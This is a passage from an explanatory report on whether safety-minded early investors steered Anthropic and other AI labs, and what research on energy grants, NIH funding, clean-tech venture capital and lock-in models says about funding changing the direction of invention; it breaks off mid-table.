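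The early donors have no share in that control. Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft, asking the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict. The jurors never reached whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, according to Daily Journal. The case therefore leaves open what a donor can enforce, though it suggests that a donor should get the conditions in writing and object early.

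### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with at least nine colleagues and founded Anthropic. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to build AI systems that were more reliable and easier to steer. Tallinn led the round. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) lists the other investors as James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy.

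An investor who leads the first large round usually gets a board seat. Tallinn declined his and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI specialist at Open Philanthropy, as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer. Both relied mostly on having chosen the right founders.

Tallinn had doubts even then. He told Semafor it was good to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". By 2023 he was saying that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Anthropic replied that its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns.

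The second round shows that a mission-minded investor's stake can pass to buyers who may not share the mission. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to AI safety causes, as its lead investor. FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the bankruptcy estate sold its roughly 8 percent of Anthropic to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, a figure that may cover only part of the stake. The estate had to raise money for FTX's creditors, so it had no reason to choose buyers for their views on AI safety.

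Larger companies had invested in Anthropic by then. Google put in $300 million in early 2023, more than twice the 2021 round, and Augment, which sells access to shares in private companies, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the company's prospectus to show that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent after the November 2026 stock-market listing, all in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

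Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply it with chips or computing capacity, and their supply contracts may matter more than their shares. These contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Who controls Anthropic now

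The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single special share, which the seven founders own through a joint company, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. If a majority of the founders agree, they can fill all three seats even if everyone who bought ordinary shares in the listing votes against them.

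Investors had slightly more power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board on which holders of preferred shares, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

As of late October 2026, the trustees were Neil Shah, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One place was vacant. The trustees choose their own successors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, a committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the decision to a vote of employees.

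GiveWell and Open Philanthropy grew out of the same circle of donors, so the early backers' ideas are still represented among the trustees even though the backers have no right to appoint any. It is less certain whether the Trust can last, because its founding agreement is not public and loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

A friendly governance structure does not guarantee a particular policy either. The Trust's present rights over the board date from February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web reported the change in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), an article on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The statement, released the day before the listing, called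 Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories. These included safety researchers but also accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, so they cannot all have had the same complaint.

The listing also changed the scale of the company's obligations. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than 900 times what Tallinn's round had raised. It had commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The founders and trustees can legally put safety ahead of revenue, but with commitments this large, a long pause would be very expensive for the company no matter who elects its directors.

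Some early investors are uneasy about the result. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which Moskovitz says he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety". Moskovitz has worried on social media that Anthropic and AI generally are advancing too quickly for society to control.

The investment may still serve its original purpose through donations. Moskovitz's stake is worth billions, and according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Anthropic has made Tallinn a billionaire. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes non-profits preparing to expand on money from the company's newly rich shareholders. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the early backers may have more influence as donors than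 they had as shareholders. That influence would come from having invested in a successful company, which any investor could have done, and the donations would have to make up for any harm the company did in the meantime.

### Safer leaders or a faster race?

Defenders of this funding can point to three leading laboratories whose founders took catastrophic risk seriously before most of the industry did. The laboratories hired safety researchers when few other companies would. If the early money had come only from people who dismissed the danger, the same systems might have been built with less research into controlling them.

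Critics argue that founders kept trying to correct the faults of one laboratory by starting another, and that each new competitor left the others less time to be careful. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had recently bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because, according to people familiar with the matter, they thought it paid too little attention to safety.

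The disagreement depends heavily on what would otherwise have existed. Suppose, for example, that two careless laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Adding a careful laboratory with a 5 percent chance raises the total to about 23 percent. But if a third careless laboratory would have taken its place, the total would have been about 27 percent, so the careful one reduced the risk.

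| Laboratories in the example | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Two careless | 19% |
| Two careless, one careful | 23% |
| Three careless | 27% |

The example leaves out the effects that laboratories have on each other. An additional careful laboratory could still lower the total risk by publishing research or setting standards that make its rivals safer, but only if each rival's risk fell from 10 percent to below about 7.7 percent. If competition from it made rivals hurry, the total risk would rise above 23 percent. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

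Somebody else would probably have funded Anthropic, although both sides tend to assume that the early backers made the difference. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, one of the most capable language models of its time, and Google was willing to invest $300 million less than two years after the first round. If others would have stepped in, Tallinn deserves little credit or blame, whether Anthropic turned out to be a careful laboratory or made the race faster. The early backers could still have changed the terms. Founders who can raise $124 million from sympathetic investors do not have to give ordinary venture funds as much control, and this may have made it easier to set up something like the Trust. But founders in great demand can often keep control anyway.

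Three cases cannot settle whether early backers steered these companies, partly because there is no similar laboratory funded only by ordinary investors to compare them with. Founders who worry about AI also seek out investors who share that worry, so a careful company with careful backers may be careful entirely because of its founders. The cases are also not independent, since Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky had joined.

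The three are also a biased sample, because they became famous by succeeding. Tallinn invested in more than 100 start-ups, and a fair test would have to count all of them, including any that shut down before outsiders had heard of them. A better test would compare teams that narrowly won safety-minded funding with teams that narrowly missed it, but there have never been enough frontier laboratories to do that.

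## Does funding change the direction of invention?

Extra funding usually produces more invention, but fewer researchers have measured whether it also changes what people invent. Researchers who have measured this found that much of the new work falls outside the funder's chosen subject, and that scientists who change subject for a grant tend to return to their old one within about five years. The best evidence comes from energy and medicine, not AI.

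Most studies count patents, often giving more weight to those that later patents cite. These counts can rise without any change in direction, for example if a solar company and an oil-drilling company both double their patents. To detect a change in direction, a researcher has to know what the patents are about and what people would have invented without the money.

### Small grants to energy start-ups

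*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compares small companies that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly lost. The department has awarded enough grants to allow this comparison, which nobody can yet make for frontier AI laboratories. It runs competitions on specific topics, such as solar-powered desalination or oil recovery from tar sands. An average competition has 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win, so the companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar apart from the grant.

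*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft of the study, put the chance of later raising venture capital at 10 percent without a grant and 19 percent with one. At $150,000 per grant, the department spent about $1.7 million for each additional company that raised venture capital ($150,000 ÷ 0.09). In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell wrote that these grants did not, on average, crowd out private money. So the companies that narrowly lost could not easily replace the grant, and early investors hope for the same additionality.

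Grant winners also invented more. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. The first grant increased citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent, employment by 19 percent and revenue by 15 percent. The US National Academies, summarising the 2017 paper, gave a much lower figure of at least 30 percent for the increase in patents. The grants clearly increased patenting, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

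Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which did far less per dollar. It had no detectable effect on employment or revenue, but Howell could not compare near-winners with near-losers because too few companies applied. The first grant helped young companies most, and its effect on patents fell by 20 percent with each previous award a company had won. This is good news for early investors, since the smaller, earlier grant made more difference.

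Howell could not see which technologies the patents covered or how companies had spent the money. Even so, the results suggest one way for a funder to change the direction of invention. If the department funds more solar companies than oil companies, and the companies it funds grow while the others stall, solar's share of invention should rise. The funder is only deciding which existing teams continue, so nobody has to change their mind about what to work on. But other funders might respond by moving money from solar to oil, and a comparison of individual companies could not detect that.

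### Venture capital and patents

The best-known estimate for venture capital comes from *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000), which covers 20 US industries over three decades. Industries patented significantly more when venture investment in them rose. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3 percent of what companies spent on research and development (R&D), but it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based economic growth, quotes the paper's estimate that a venture dollar was about three times as potent as a corporate research dollar in stimulating patents.

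A promising new technology could both attract investors and produce patents, even if the investors contributed nothing. To deal with this, Kortum and Lerner used a 1979 policy change that increased venture fundraising for reasons unrelated to any particular technology. However, they measured the amount of invention in each industry, so their result cannot show whether investors changed what companies within an industry were working on.

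Investors might also simply be good at picking companies that were about to succeed. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, addresses this by studying what happened after the investment, when a new airline route made it easier for investors to visit. In 1988, for instance, Delta began flying directly between Boston and Salt Lake City, which shortened the journey from Flagship Ventures in Massachusetts to Anesta, a drug company it was funding in Utah. The paper compares companies like Anesta with others whose investors had no new route, and accounts for local booms at both ends of the journey.

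The data covered 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006. After a new route opened, a company's patents rose by 3.1 percent and citations per patent by 5.8 percent. Its chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. These effects are small, but the average route saved only about two hours on a round trip, so the full effect of an involved investor is probably larger. The gains came mainly from visits by the lead investor, who usually has the most say in the company.

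So investors do more than pick winners. But Bernstein and colleagues measured the number and quality of patents, not their subject. An investor who visits the makers of the nurses' tool more often may help them improve it, though the study provides no evidence that visits would turn a call-centre company into a medical one.

### How much invention stays on the funder's topic?

*The Economics of Science* (Myers 2023) describes two studies that come closer to measuring direction. In one, from 2022, Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied the same Department of Energy grants. Some US states add between 25 and 100 percent to a federal award, so a technology gets extra money if the companies working on it happen to be in those states. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the grant topics with that of patents to see where the additional inventions appeared.

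Each extra $1 million in grants produced about 2.9 patents worldwide. Only 37 percent of them closely matched the topic the department had asked for, while 40 percent matched it moderately and 23 percent weakly. The companies that received the money produced only about a quarter of the new patents, and foreign companies and inventors produced 40 percent. One grant recipient, Subsurface Insights, began by monitoring contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers.

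The other study, by Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors (2019), is about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Review panels score grant applications, but the NIH funds them by rank rather than raw score. It can therefore fund one proposal and reject another that is equally good, and some areas of research get more money than their quality alone would justify. The researchers used these cases to estimate the effects of additional funding.

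Myers reports that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 more industry patents, and that half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to fund. Bryan and Williams's economics review *Innovation* cites earlier work in which Bhaven Sampat found the same proportion among drug patents that cite NIH-funded research.

A funder who cares about health in general may welcome this, but half the patents are of no direct use to one who wants progress on a particular disease. The half that landed in the intended area is still far more than chance would produce. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of them focused on a group of diseases, and if the patents had spread evenly across them, fewer than 4 percent would have landed in the intended one. So the funding did change the direction of invention, though much less precisely than one would expect from the funder's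 budget.

Myers found that extra patenting in one area did not reduce patenting in another, so the funding in that case increased the total rather than only moving inventors between areas. A funder can therefore steer invention by adding research in one area without taking any away from others.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder could also try to attract people who would otherwise work on something else, but this is expensive. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a specific subject, such as paediatric brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the subject the NIH had requested.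 Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also used the sums on offer and scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money a scientist would want in return for changing subject. A 30 percent change, a size he often saw in the data, would take roughly $4 million. That is much more than any common type of NIH grant pays, and about 27 times the $150,000 at the top of the typical range for EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund.

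When scientists decided whether to apply, money mattered much less than familiarity with the subject. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's work, reports that past work in the top 1 percent for similarity to the requested subject had about 100 times the effect of past work at the 80th percentile.

The cheapest way to change the direction of research is therefore to fund people who already want to work on the subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the grants' extra cost. But these people may do the work without the grant, so a funder who chooses them has to worry more about additionality. The safety-minded backers of DeepMind and Anthropic had the same problem, since they chose founders who already shared their fears.

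Funding may also achieve less than it seems to because researchers are scarce. Bryan and Williams cite a 1998 study by Austan Goolsbee, who argued that up to half of any increase in US defence research spending went on higher wages for scientists already in the field. If the same were true of medical AI, an extra $10 million could pay for as little as $5 million of additional research, at least until more people had trained for the work.

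Companies may find it easier than grant-makers to change what researchers do. Bryan and Williams describe evidence that scientists accept lower pay to choose their own projects, so an employer can get more control over what they work on by paying them more. A chief executive can also move a team to a new product within a month, whereas a grant-maker such as the NIH has to wait for researchers to apply. This matters for AI because so many of its leading researchers work for companies.

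Very large programmes may have more lasting effects. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran America's civilian research effort during the Second World War. They concluded that it permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies it had funded, and that it still affected local clusters of invention in the 1970s. But the wartime government also bought enormous quantities of equipment such as radar, so research funding may not explain the whole effect. Few private investors could match either the research spending or the purchasing.

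### What venture investors prefer

Venture investors change the direction of invention partly through the kinds of project they reject. Lerner and Nanda, two economists sympathetic to venture capital, worry in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of technologies meets investors' requirements, and that relatively few investors shape where much of the money goes.

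Venture funds invest in a narrow range of technologies because of how the funds work. A typical fund has about ten years to invest its money and return it, and looks for companies that could repay the investment ten to a hundred times over. Software suits this well because a small team can find out within a year or two whether anybody wants the product, whereas a new battery chemistry may need a decade of work and a factory to reach that point.

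Investors' methods can narrow the range further. Some venture funds screen start-ups with AI, which has little relevant data for judging a company unlike those it was trained on. Maxime Bonelli, then a doctoral student at HEC Paris, studied funds that had begun using AI this way. He compared each start-up's business description with those of earlier venture-backed companies in the same industry. According to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, the funds got better at identifying companies that would survive and raise more money, but only among those that resembled past companies. They also became less likely to back companies that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

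Bonelli used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service to separate cause from coincidence. The service made starting a software company cheaper, which left investors in some industries with many more proposals to read and a stronger reason to automate that work. The weakness of this method is that cheap computing also changed the kinds of company people founded, so some of the shift towards familiar businesses could have come from the start-ups themselves. And a fund that rejects an unusual company changes what gets built only if no other fund backs that company.

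Bonelli's finding is one of the few on venture capital and the direction of invention, and it should worry anyone hoping to fund the nurses' tool. A screening program would find hundreds of past companies like a call-centre start-up, but very few that sold diagnostic software to rural clinics.

### The clean-technology boom

The largest test of whether venture money can push technology in a chosen direction began in about 2006. Rising fuel prices, new tax credits and growing concern about climate change persuaded Silicon Valley investors that clean energy would be a huge market. John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". Most of these investors cared more about profit than about steering technology, but few groups of private investors have ever put so much money behind a social goal.

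Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) that venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. Annual investment fell from more than $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013. Founders started 75 clean-technology companies in 2007 and 24 in 2013. More than 90 percent of the companies that raised their first large venture round after 2007 failed to return even the money invested in that round.

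The losses varied a great deal by type of company:

| Type of clean-technology company | Approximate return per dollar invested in the first large round |
|---|---|
| Software | $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other, such as consulting and waste processing | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

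These figures are rough. Gaddy and colleagues relied on public data, which often left out acquisition prices, and they assumed the first-round investors still owned 12 percent of each company at the end. They also counted a company as failed if it had gone three years without new funding or a sale. The period they studied excludes Tesla's first venture round, in 2004, which had returned about 26 times the investment by the time the company went public in 2010.

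Gaddy and colleagues blame a poor fit between clean energy and venture capital, and give four reasons for it. Developing new science took longer than the three to five years investors were willing to wait. Companies needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They sold into commodity markets with very thin margins. And energy companies and large industrial companies rarely bought risky start-ups, whereas drug companies often buy start-ups before their products reach the market.

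Clean technology investors needed quick returns, so they changed what they funded instead of changing the direction of energy technology. From 2010 they moved the money they still had in the sector towards software and project finance. Some of their companies followed, including Bridgelux, an LED lighting maker that sold its remaining hardware business to concentrate on software-enabled lighting.

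### Was the problem capital or demand?

van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, challenge part of this explanation. They used data on 149,358 American start-ups in clean energy, electric vehicles, biotechnology and information technology. If the need for capital was the main problem, then clean-energy companies built around software should have kept doing well. They needed about $50 million after their first large round, compared with $94 million for other clean-energy companies. They did do well at first, but those funded after 2014 had as little success as the rest. Biotechnology companies needed about $80 million each, and venture investors kept backing them successfully.

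Van den Heuvel and Popp also looked for signs that good clean-energy companies were going unfunded. If funds were scarce, investors could back only the best companies, and these should have done much better than the companies investors turned down. In information technology, start-ups that raised a large first venture round were 39 percentage points more likely to go public or find a buyer than those that did not. In clean energy without a software element, the gap was 11 points, and for companies founded from 2010 onwards it was too small to distinguish from zero. A weakness of this test is that it assumes investors could tell which clean-energy companies were best.

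Van den Heuvel and Popp's own explanation is weak demand. Cleaner air and a more stable climate are externalities, meaning that they benefit people other than the buyer and seller, so customers will not pay the full value of clean energy unless a government makes pollution expensive. To test this, they compared start-up funding before and after January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won the late Ted Kennedy's seat in the US Senate, which made a national climate law very unlikely. Clean-energy companies made up 4.9 percent of the start-ups that raised a first large round in the nine months before Brown's win and 3.7 percent in the nine months after.

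The clean-energy companies that investors backed after the election also did better, as one would expect if investors had become more selective. Among companies funded within six months of the vote, those funded after it were 42 percentage points more likely to raise another round than those funded before it, after adjusting for the same difference among information technology companies. But this estimate rests on very few companies. When the researchers widened the window to nine months, they still had only about 34 clean-energy companies, and the gap shrank to 25 points and was no longer statistically significant. Falling gas prices and cheap Chinese solar panels were also hurting American clean-energy companies in the same period, and the comparison with information technology companies cannot remove those effects.

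Both explanations probably contain some truth, since weak demand delays profits, and a company that has to wait longer for profits needs more capital. But they have different implications for someone trying to steer invention. A patient investor could succeed where an ordinary venture fund failed if Gaddy and colleagues are right, but would only keep companies without customers in business for longer if van den Heuvel and Popp are right.

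The evidence on public money fits the second view slightly better. Clean-energy and electric-vehicle start-ups that received government money within two years of launching were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a first large venture round, but after that round they were no more likely than other companies to go public or be acquired. Howell did find that grants increased revenue, so early money helped companies progress, but in many cases not as far as a sale or public listing.

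Solar power itself kept advancing. Solyndra, Nanosolar and other venture-backed companies had bet on a thin-film alternative to silicon, but they lost to cheap conventional panels from China. Government purchase guarantees had helped create a market for those panels. Investors who had wanted the world to use more solar power saw that happen, though mostly not through the companies or technology they had funded. Their money may still have trained engineers or produced ideas that others used later, but neither study measured that.

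### From energy and medicine to AI

None of these studies measured whether money can change the direction of AI, which differs from energy and medicine in important ways. One is that money is much less scarce in AI. Cohen et al. (2026), who reviewed America's small-business research grants agency by agency, describe energy as a field with thin private markets, high technical uncertainty and long development times. Howell found the strongest effects among companies that were short of money. AI companies now receive more than four fifths of US venture investment, so another $150,000 would probably change less for a typical AI start-up than it did for a solar company in 2005. It could still change a lot for an AI project that ordinary investors overlook.

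Patents are also a poor guide to AI. Much of what makes an AI product useful comes from its training data, software and the skill of the people who build it, which companies often keep secret. Even a perfect count of patents might not distinguish the nurses' tool from the call-centre tool, because both could depend on the same method for getting a language model to ask good questions.

Work on AI probably spreads to other uses more easily than work on a disease or a type of solar panel. If a medical start-up finds a way to stop a model generating false information, call centres will want it too. An investor who funds only clinical AI, hoping to favour it over automation, could still end up speeding up automation. Only things specific to the original project, such as patient records, regulatory approval or nurses' trust, are likely to stay with it.

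Changing subject may cost less in AI. A biologist who moves from one disease to another may have to replace years of specialised knowledge and equipment, which helps explain Myers's $4 million estimate. An engineer who builds products on a general-purpose model can move from refund tools to patient-triage tools with much less retraining. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for AI engineers, but if the cost is as low as it appears, an investor could redirect them for less money, and the next investor could redirect them back just as easily.

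The clean-technology boom is a closer parallel for some AI companies than for others. Most AI start-ups sell software, and software companies were the only clean-technology companies that made money for their early investors. A company training a frontier model is more like the solar manufacturers because it needs enormous sums before it can sell anything, although its investors have so far kept funding it. The call-centre tool has customers who gain directly from lower costs, but the nurses' tool serves clinics that can pay very little, and some safety products mainly protect people who will never buy them. An early investor in either of these last two kinds of product would need to find someone to pay for it as well as someone to build it. In Rwanda, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have offered to pay on the clinics' behalf.

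## When does an early lead last?

An early lead lasts when being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, and fades when the next improvement is more profitable in the field that is behind. Economists have modeled both cases, and the best available estimates, from automation, medicine and cars, suggest that leads usually fade. However, those estimates are weaker evidence than they look, and AI may behave differently.

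Studies of research funding found that scientists who changed subject for a grant gradually returned to their old one, but America's wartime research programme seems to have shifted invention for decades.

### How chance can lock in a technology

Many technologies get better as more people use them, because users find faults and makers learn to fix them. This is a case of increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive the more people use or develop it. According to Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a summary of Arthur's work, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not work out which firm that would be.

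Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that small accidents can lock an economy into one technology, which may not be the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies then have trouble dislodging it. An earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a dog running into the road might be enough to determine which side that is.

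The model works the same way. Suppose hospitals are choosing between an AI assistant that advises nurses and an automatic system that makes the diagnosis itself. Half naturally prefer the assistant and half the automatic system. They choose one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Each tool improves with every hospital that adopts it, so a hospital will give up its natural preference if the other tool gets far enough ahead, say by ten hospitals.

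At first the lead wanders up and down like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. Once either tool leads by ten, every later hospital chooses it and the other tool never gains another customer. If an investor pays for a few hospitals to adopt the assistant before the others choose, the chance that the assistant wins is:

(10 + head start) ÷ 20

| Assistant's head start | Chance of winning if hospitals switch at a lead of 10 | Chance of winning if hospitals switch at a lead of 100 |
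|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hospital | 55% | 50.5% |
| 5 hospitals | 75% | 52.5% |

The switching point is higher, and lock-in takes longer, when hospitals care more about their own needs or when each new user improves the tool less. If no tool has a head start, an average of 100 hospitals choose a tool before lock-in when the switching point is 10, and 10,000 when it is 100.

A small difference in demand can outweigh an early lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for markets in which one kind of customer is more common. If 55 percent of hospitals naturally prefer the automatic system and the switching point is ten, the automatic system wins 88 percent of the time. The assistant would need a head start of seven hospitals to become a slight favourite, and a head start of ten to be certain of winning.

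### Why early money is cheap

The market can also lock in the worse tool when all the hospitals have the same needs. Suppose the automatic system is worth 10 to the first hospital, and 1 more for each hospital already using it. The assistant is worth only 8 at first, but gains 2 for each hospital already using it. The first hospital picks the automatic system, which makes it more attractive to the second, and each later hospital picks it too. After ten hospitals, the automatic system is worth 20 to the next one. If those ten had all chosen the assistant, it would be worth 28.

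An investor could have prevented this at the start with a subsidy of just over 2, enough to persuade the first hospital and then the second to choose the assistant. After ten hospitals have chosen the automatic system, the next one needs a subsidy of 12 to choose the assistant, the one after that needs 10, and the total subsidy needed is just over 42. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to support it at the outset.

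But the investor has to know at the start, when people can see only that the assistant is worse, that it will improve faster. Arthur acknowledged this problem and also pointed out that exploring many unproven technologies is expensive.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. AI companies do both, so a rival with more money could cut its prices and take the lead. Unless the market has already locked in, a competitor that raises a billion dollars could overcome the head start from an investor's $10 million. The second assumption is that customers look only at past adoption. If they also try to guess which technology will win, lock-in becomes more likely, as Arthur found. A respected investor's backing could then matter more than the number of hospitals the investor pays for.

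Increasing returns can also run out. A tool trained on data from 10,000 hospitals may improve little with data from the next 10,000. Arthur showed that two technologies can share a market if their improvements level off before either drives out the other. If extra users make a technology less attractive, as when a country uses up its good sites for hydroelectric dams, customers move to whichever option is behind and the early lead stops mattering.

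### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is an even simpler model of early advantage. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

Red's share eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere. When the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The expected final share, meaning the average over many repetitions, equals the starting share. After one draw from the original urn, red has either 2/3 or 1/3 of the balls with equal probability, which averages 1/2, and the average stays at 1/2 after every later draw.

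If an investor adds one red ball before the first draw, red starts with two of the three balls, and its expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour, the same extra ball would raise red's expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505. To reach 2/3 in that urn, the investor would have to add 50 red balls.

Early money therefore has more influence per dollar, but its result is very uncertain. Even with the extra ball in the small urn, black ends up with the majority a quarter of the time. In the urn of fifty each, red's share ends up between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, with or without an extra ball. A technology is usually expensive to change by the time an investor can see where it is going.

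The urn also shows why an investor's success is poor evidence of influence. With the investor's red ball in the small urn, red wins a majority 75 percent of the time, but it would have done so 50 percent of the time without that ball. So in two thirds of the cases where red wins, it would have won anyway. Nobody can rerun the history of AI without a particular investor to see whether that investor made a difference.

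How much a new investment can shift the direction of AI depends partly on how much money has already gone into the use it funds. AI for rural clinics appears to have received far less than AI as a whole, so the same investment would probably shift it more.

In the standard urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals red's current share. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies systems in which the two can differ. Suppose someone draws three balls each time and adds one of the majority colour. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the chance of adding another red is about 65 percent, so red tends to pull further ahead, and eventually one colour fills almost the whole urn. If a coin toss decides the colour instead, red's share drifts back to half and the investor's extra ball has no lasting effect. The standard urn falls exactly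 between these two processes. Whether early money has a lasting effect on AI depends on which process AI resembles.

### Two forces on inventors

Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* offers a way to tell when an early lead lasts. It models the choices of inventors, whereas Arthur models those of users. A fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as automation and tools that make workers more productive. Each scientist works on whichever pays better. When one technology gets ahead, two forces change how much working on it pays.

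The degree of path dependence, delta (δ), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much past advances in a technology make further advances in it easier. If automation's stock of inventions doubles relative to its rival's, a scientist's productivity in automation rises by a factor of 2^δ relative to the rival field. With Acemoglu's estimate of 0.23 for automation, the rise is about 17 percent.

The elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), measures how easily the economy can replace one technology's inputs with the other's. Strictly, it applies to the kinds of labour that work with each technology. A sigma of 2 means that if one kind becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other, its relative use falls by about 2 percent. A technology that gets ahead makes its own products plentiful and cheap, which lowers the profit from its next invention, and sigma determines by how much. Doubling automation's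 relative lead multiplies the relative profit from each new automation invention by 2^(−1/σ). With a sigma of 1.69, the estimate for automation, the relative profit falls by about 34 percent.

Multiplying the two effects gives the overall change in a scientist's reward:

2^δ × 2^(−1/σ) = 1.17 × 0.66 ≈ 0.78

So after automation's lead doubles, working on automation pays 22 percent less than before, relative to working on its rival. Scientists move to the rival field until the two pay equally again. An investor who paid for the extra automation research would advance the technology for a while, but the balance between the two fields would return to where it started.

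If delta were 0.7, the first factor would be 1.62 and the product 1.08. Working on automation would pay 8 percent more because automation was ahead, which would attract more scientists and increase its lead. From almost every starting position, eventually only one of the two technologies would advance.

If delta times sigma is less than 1, a temporary push fades. If it is greater than 1, there is a tipping point, and the starting position decides which technology wins. Even then, an investor's push has a permanent effect only if it carries the technology past the tipping point, whose location depends partly on market size and prices.

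### What the estimates show

Acemoglu estimated delta and sigma from changes in the demand for different technologies:

- For automation, he used the ageing of the workforce in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, because a shortage of younger workers increases the market for machines.
- For medicine, he used changes in the burden of 279 diseases and the number of scientific articles about each.
- For cars, he used fuel prices and the clean and dirty patents of 3,412 companies.

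| Technologies | Delta | Sigma | Delta × sigma | Highest value in other versions of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and other inventions | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
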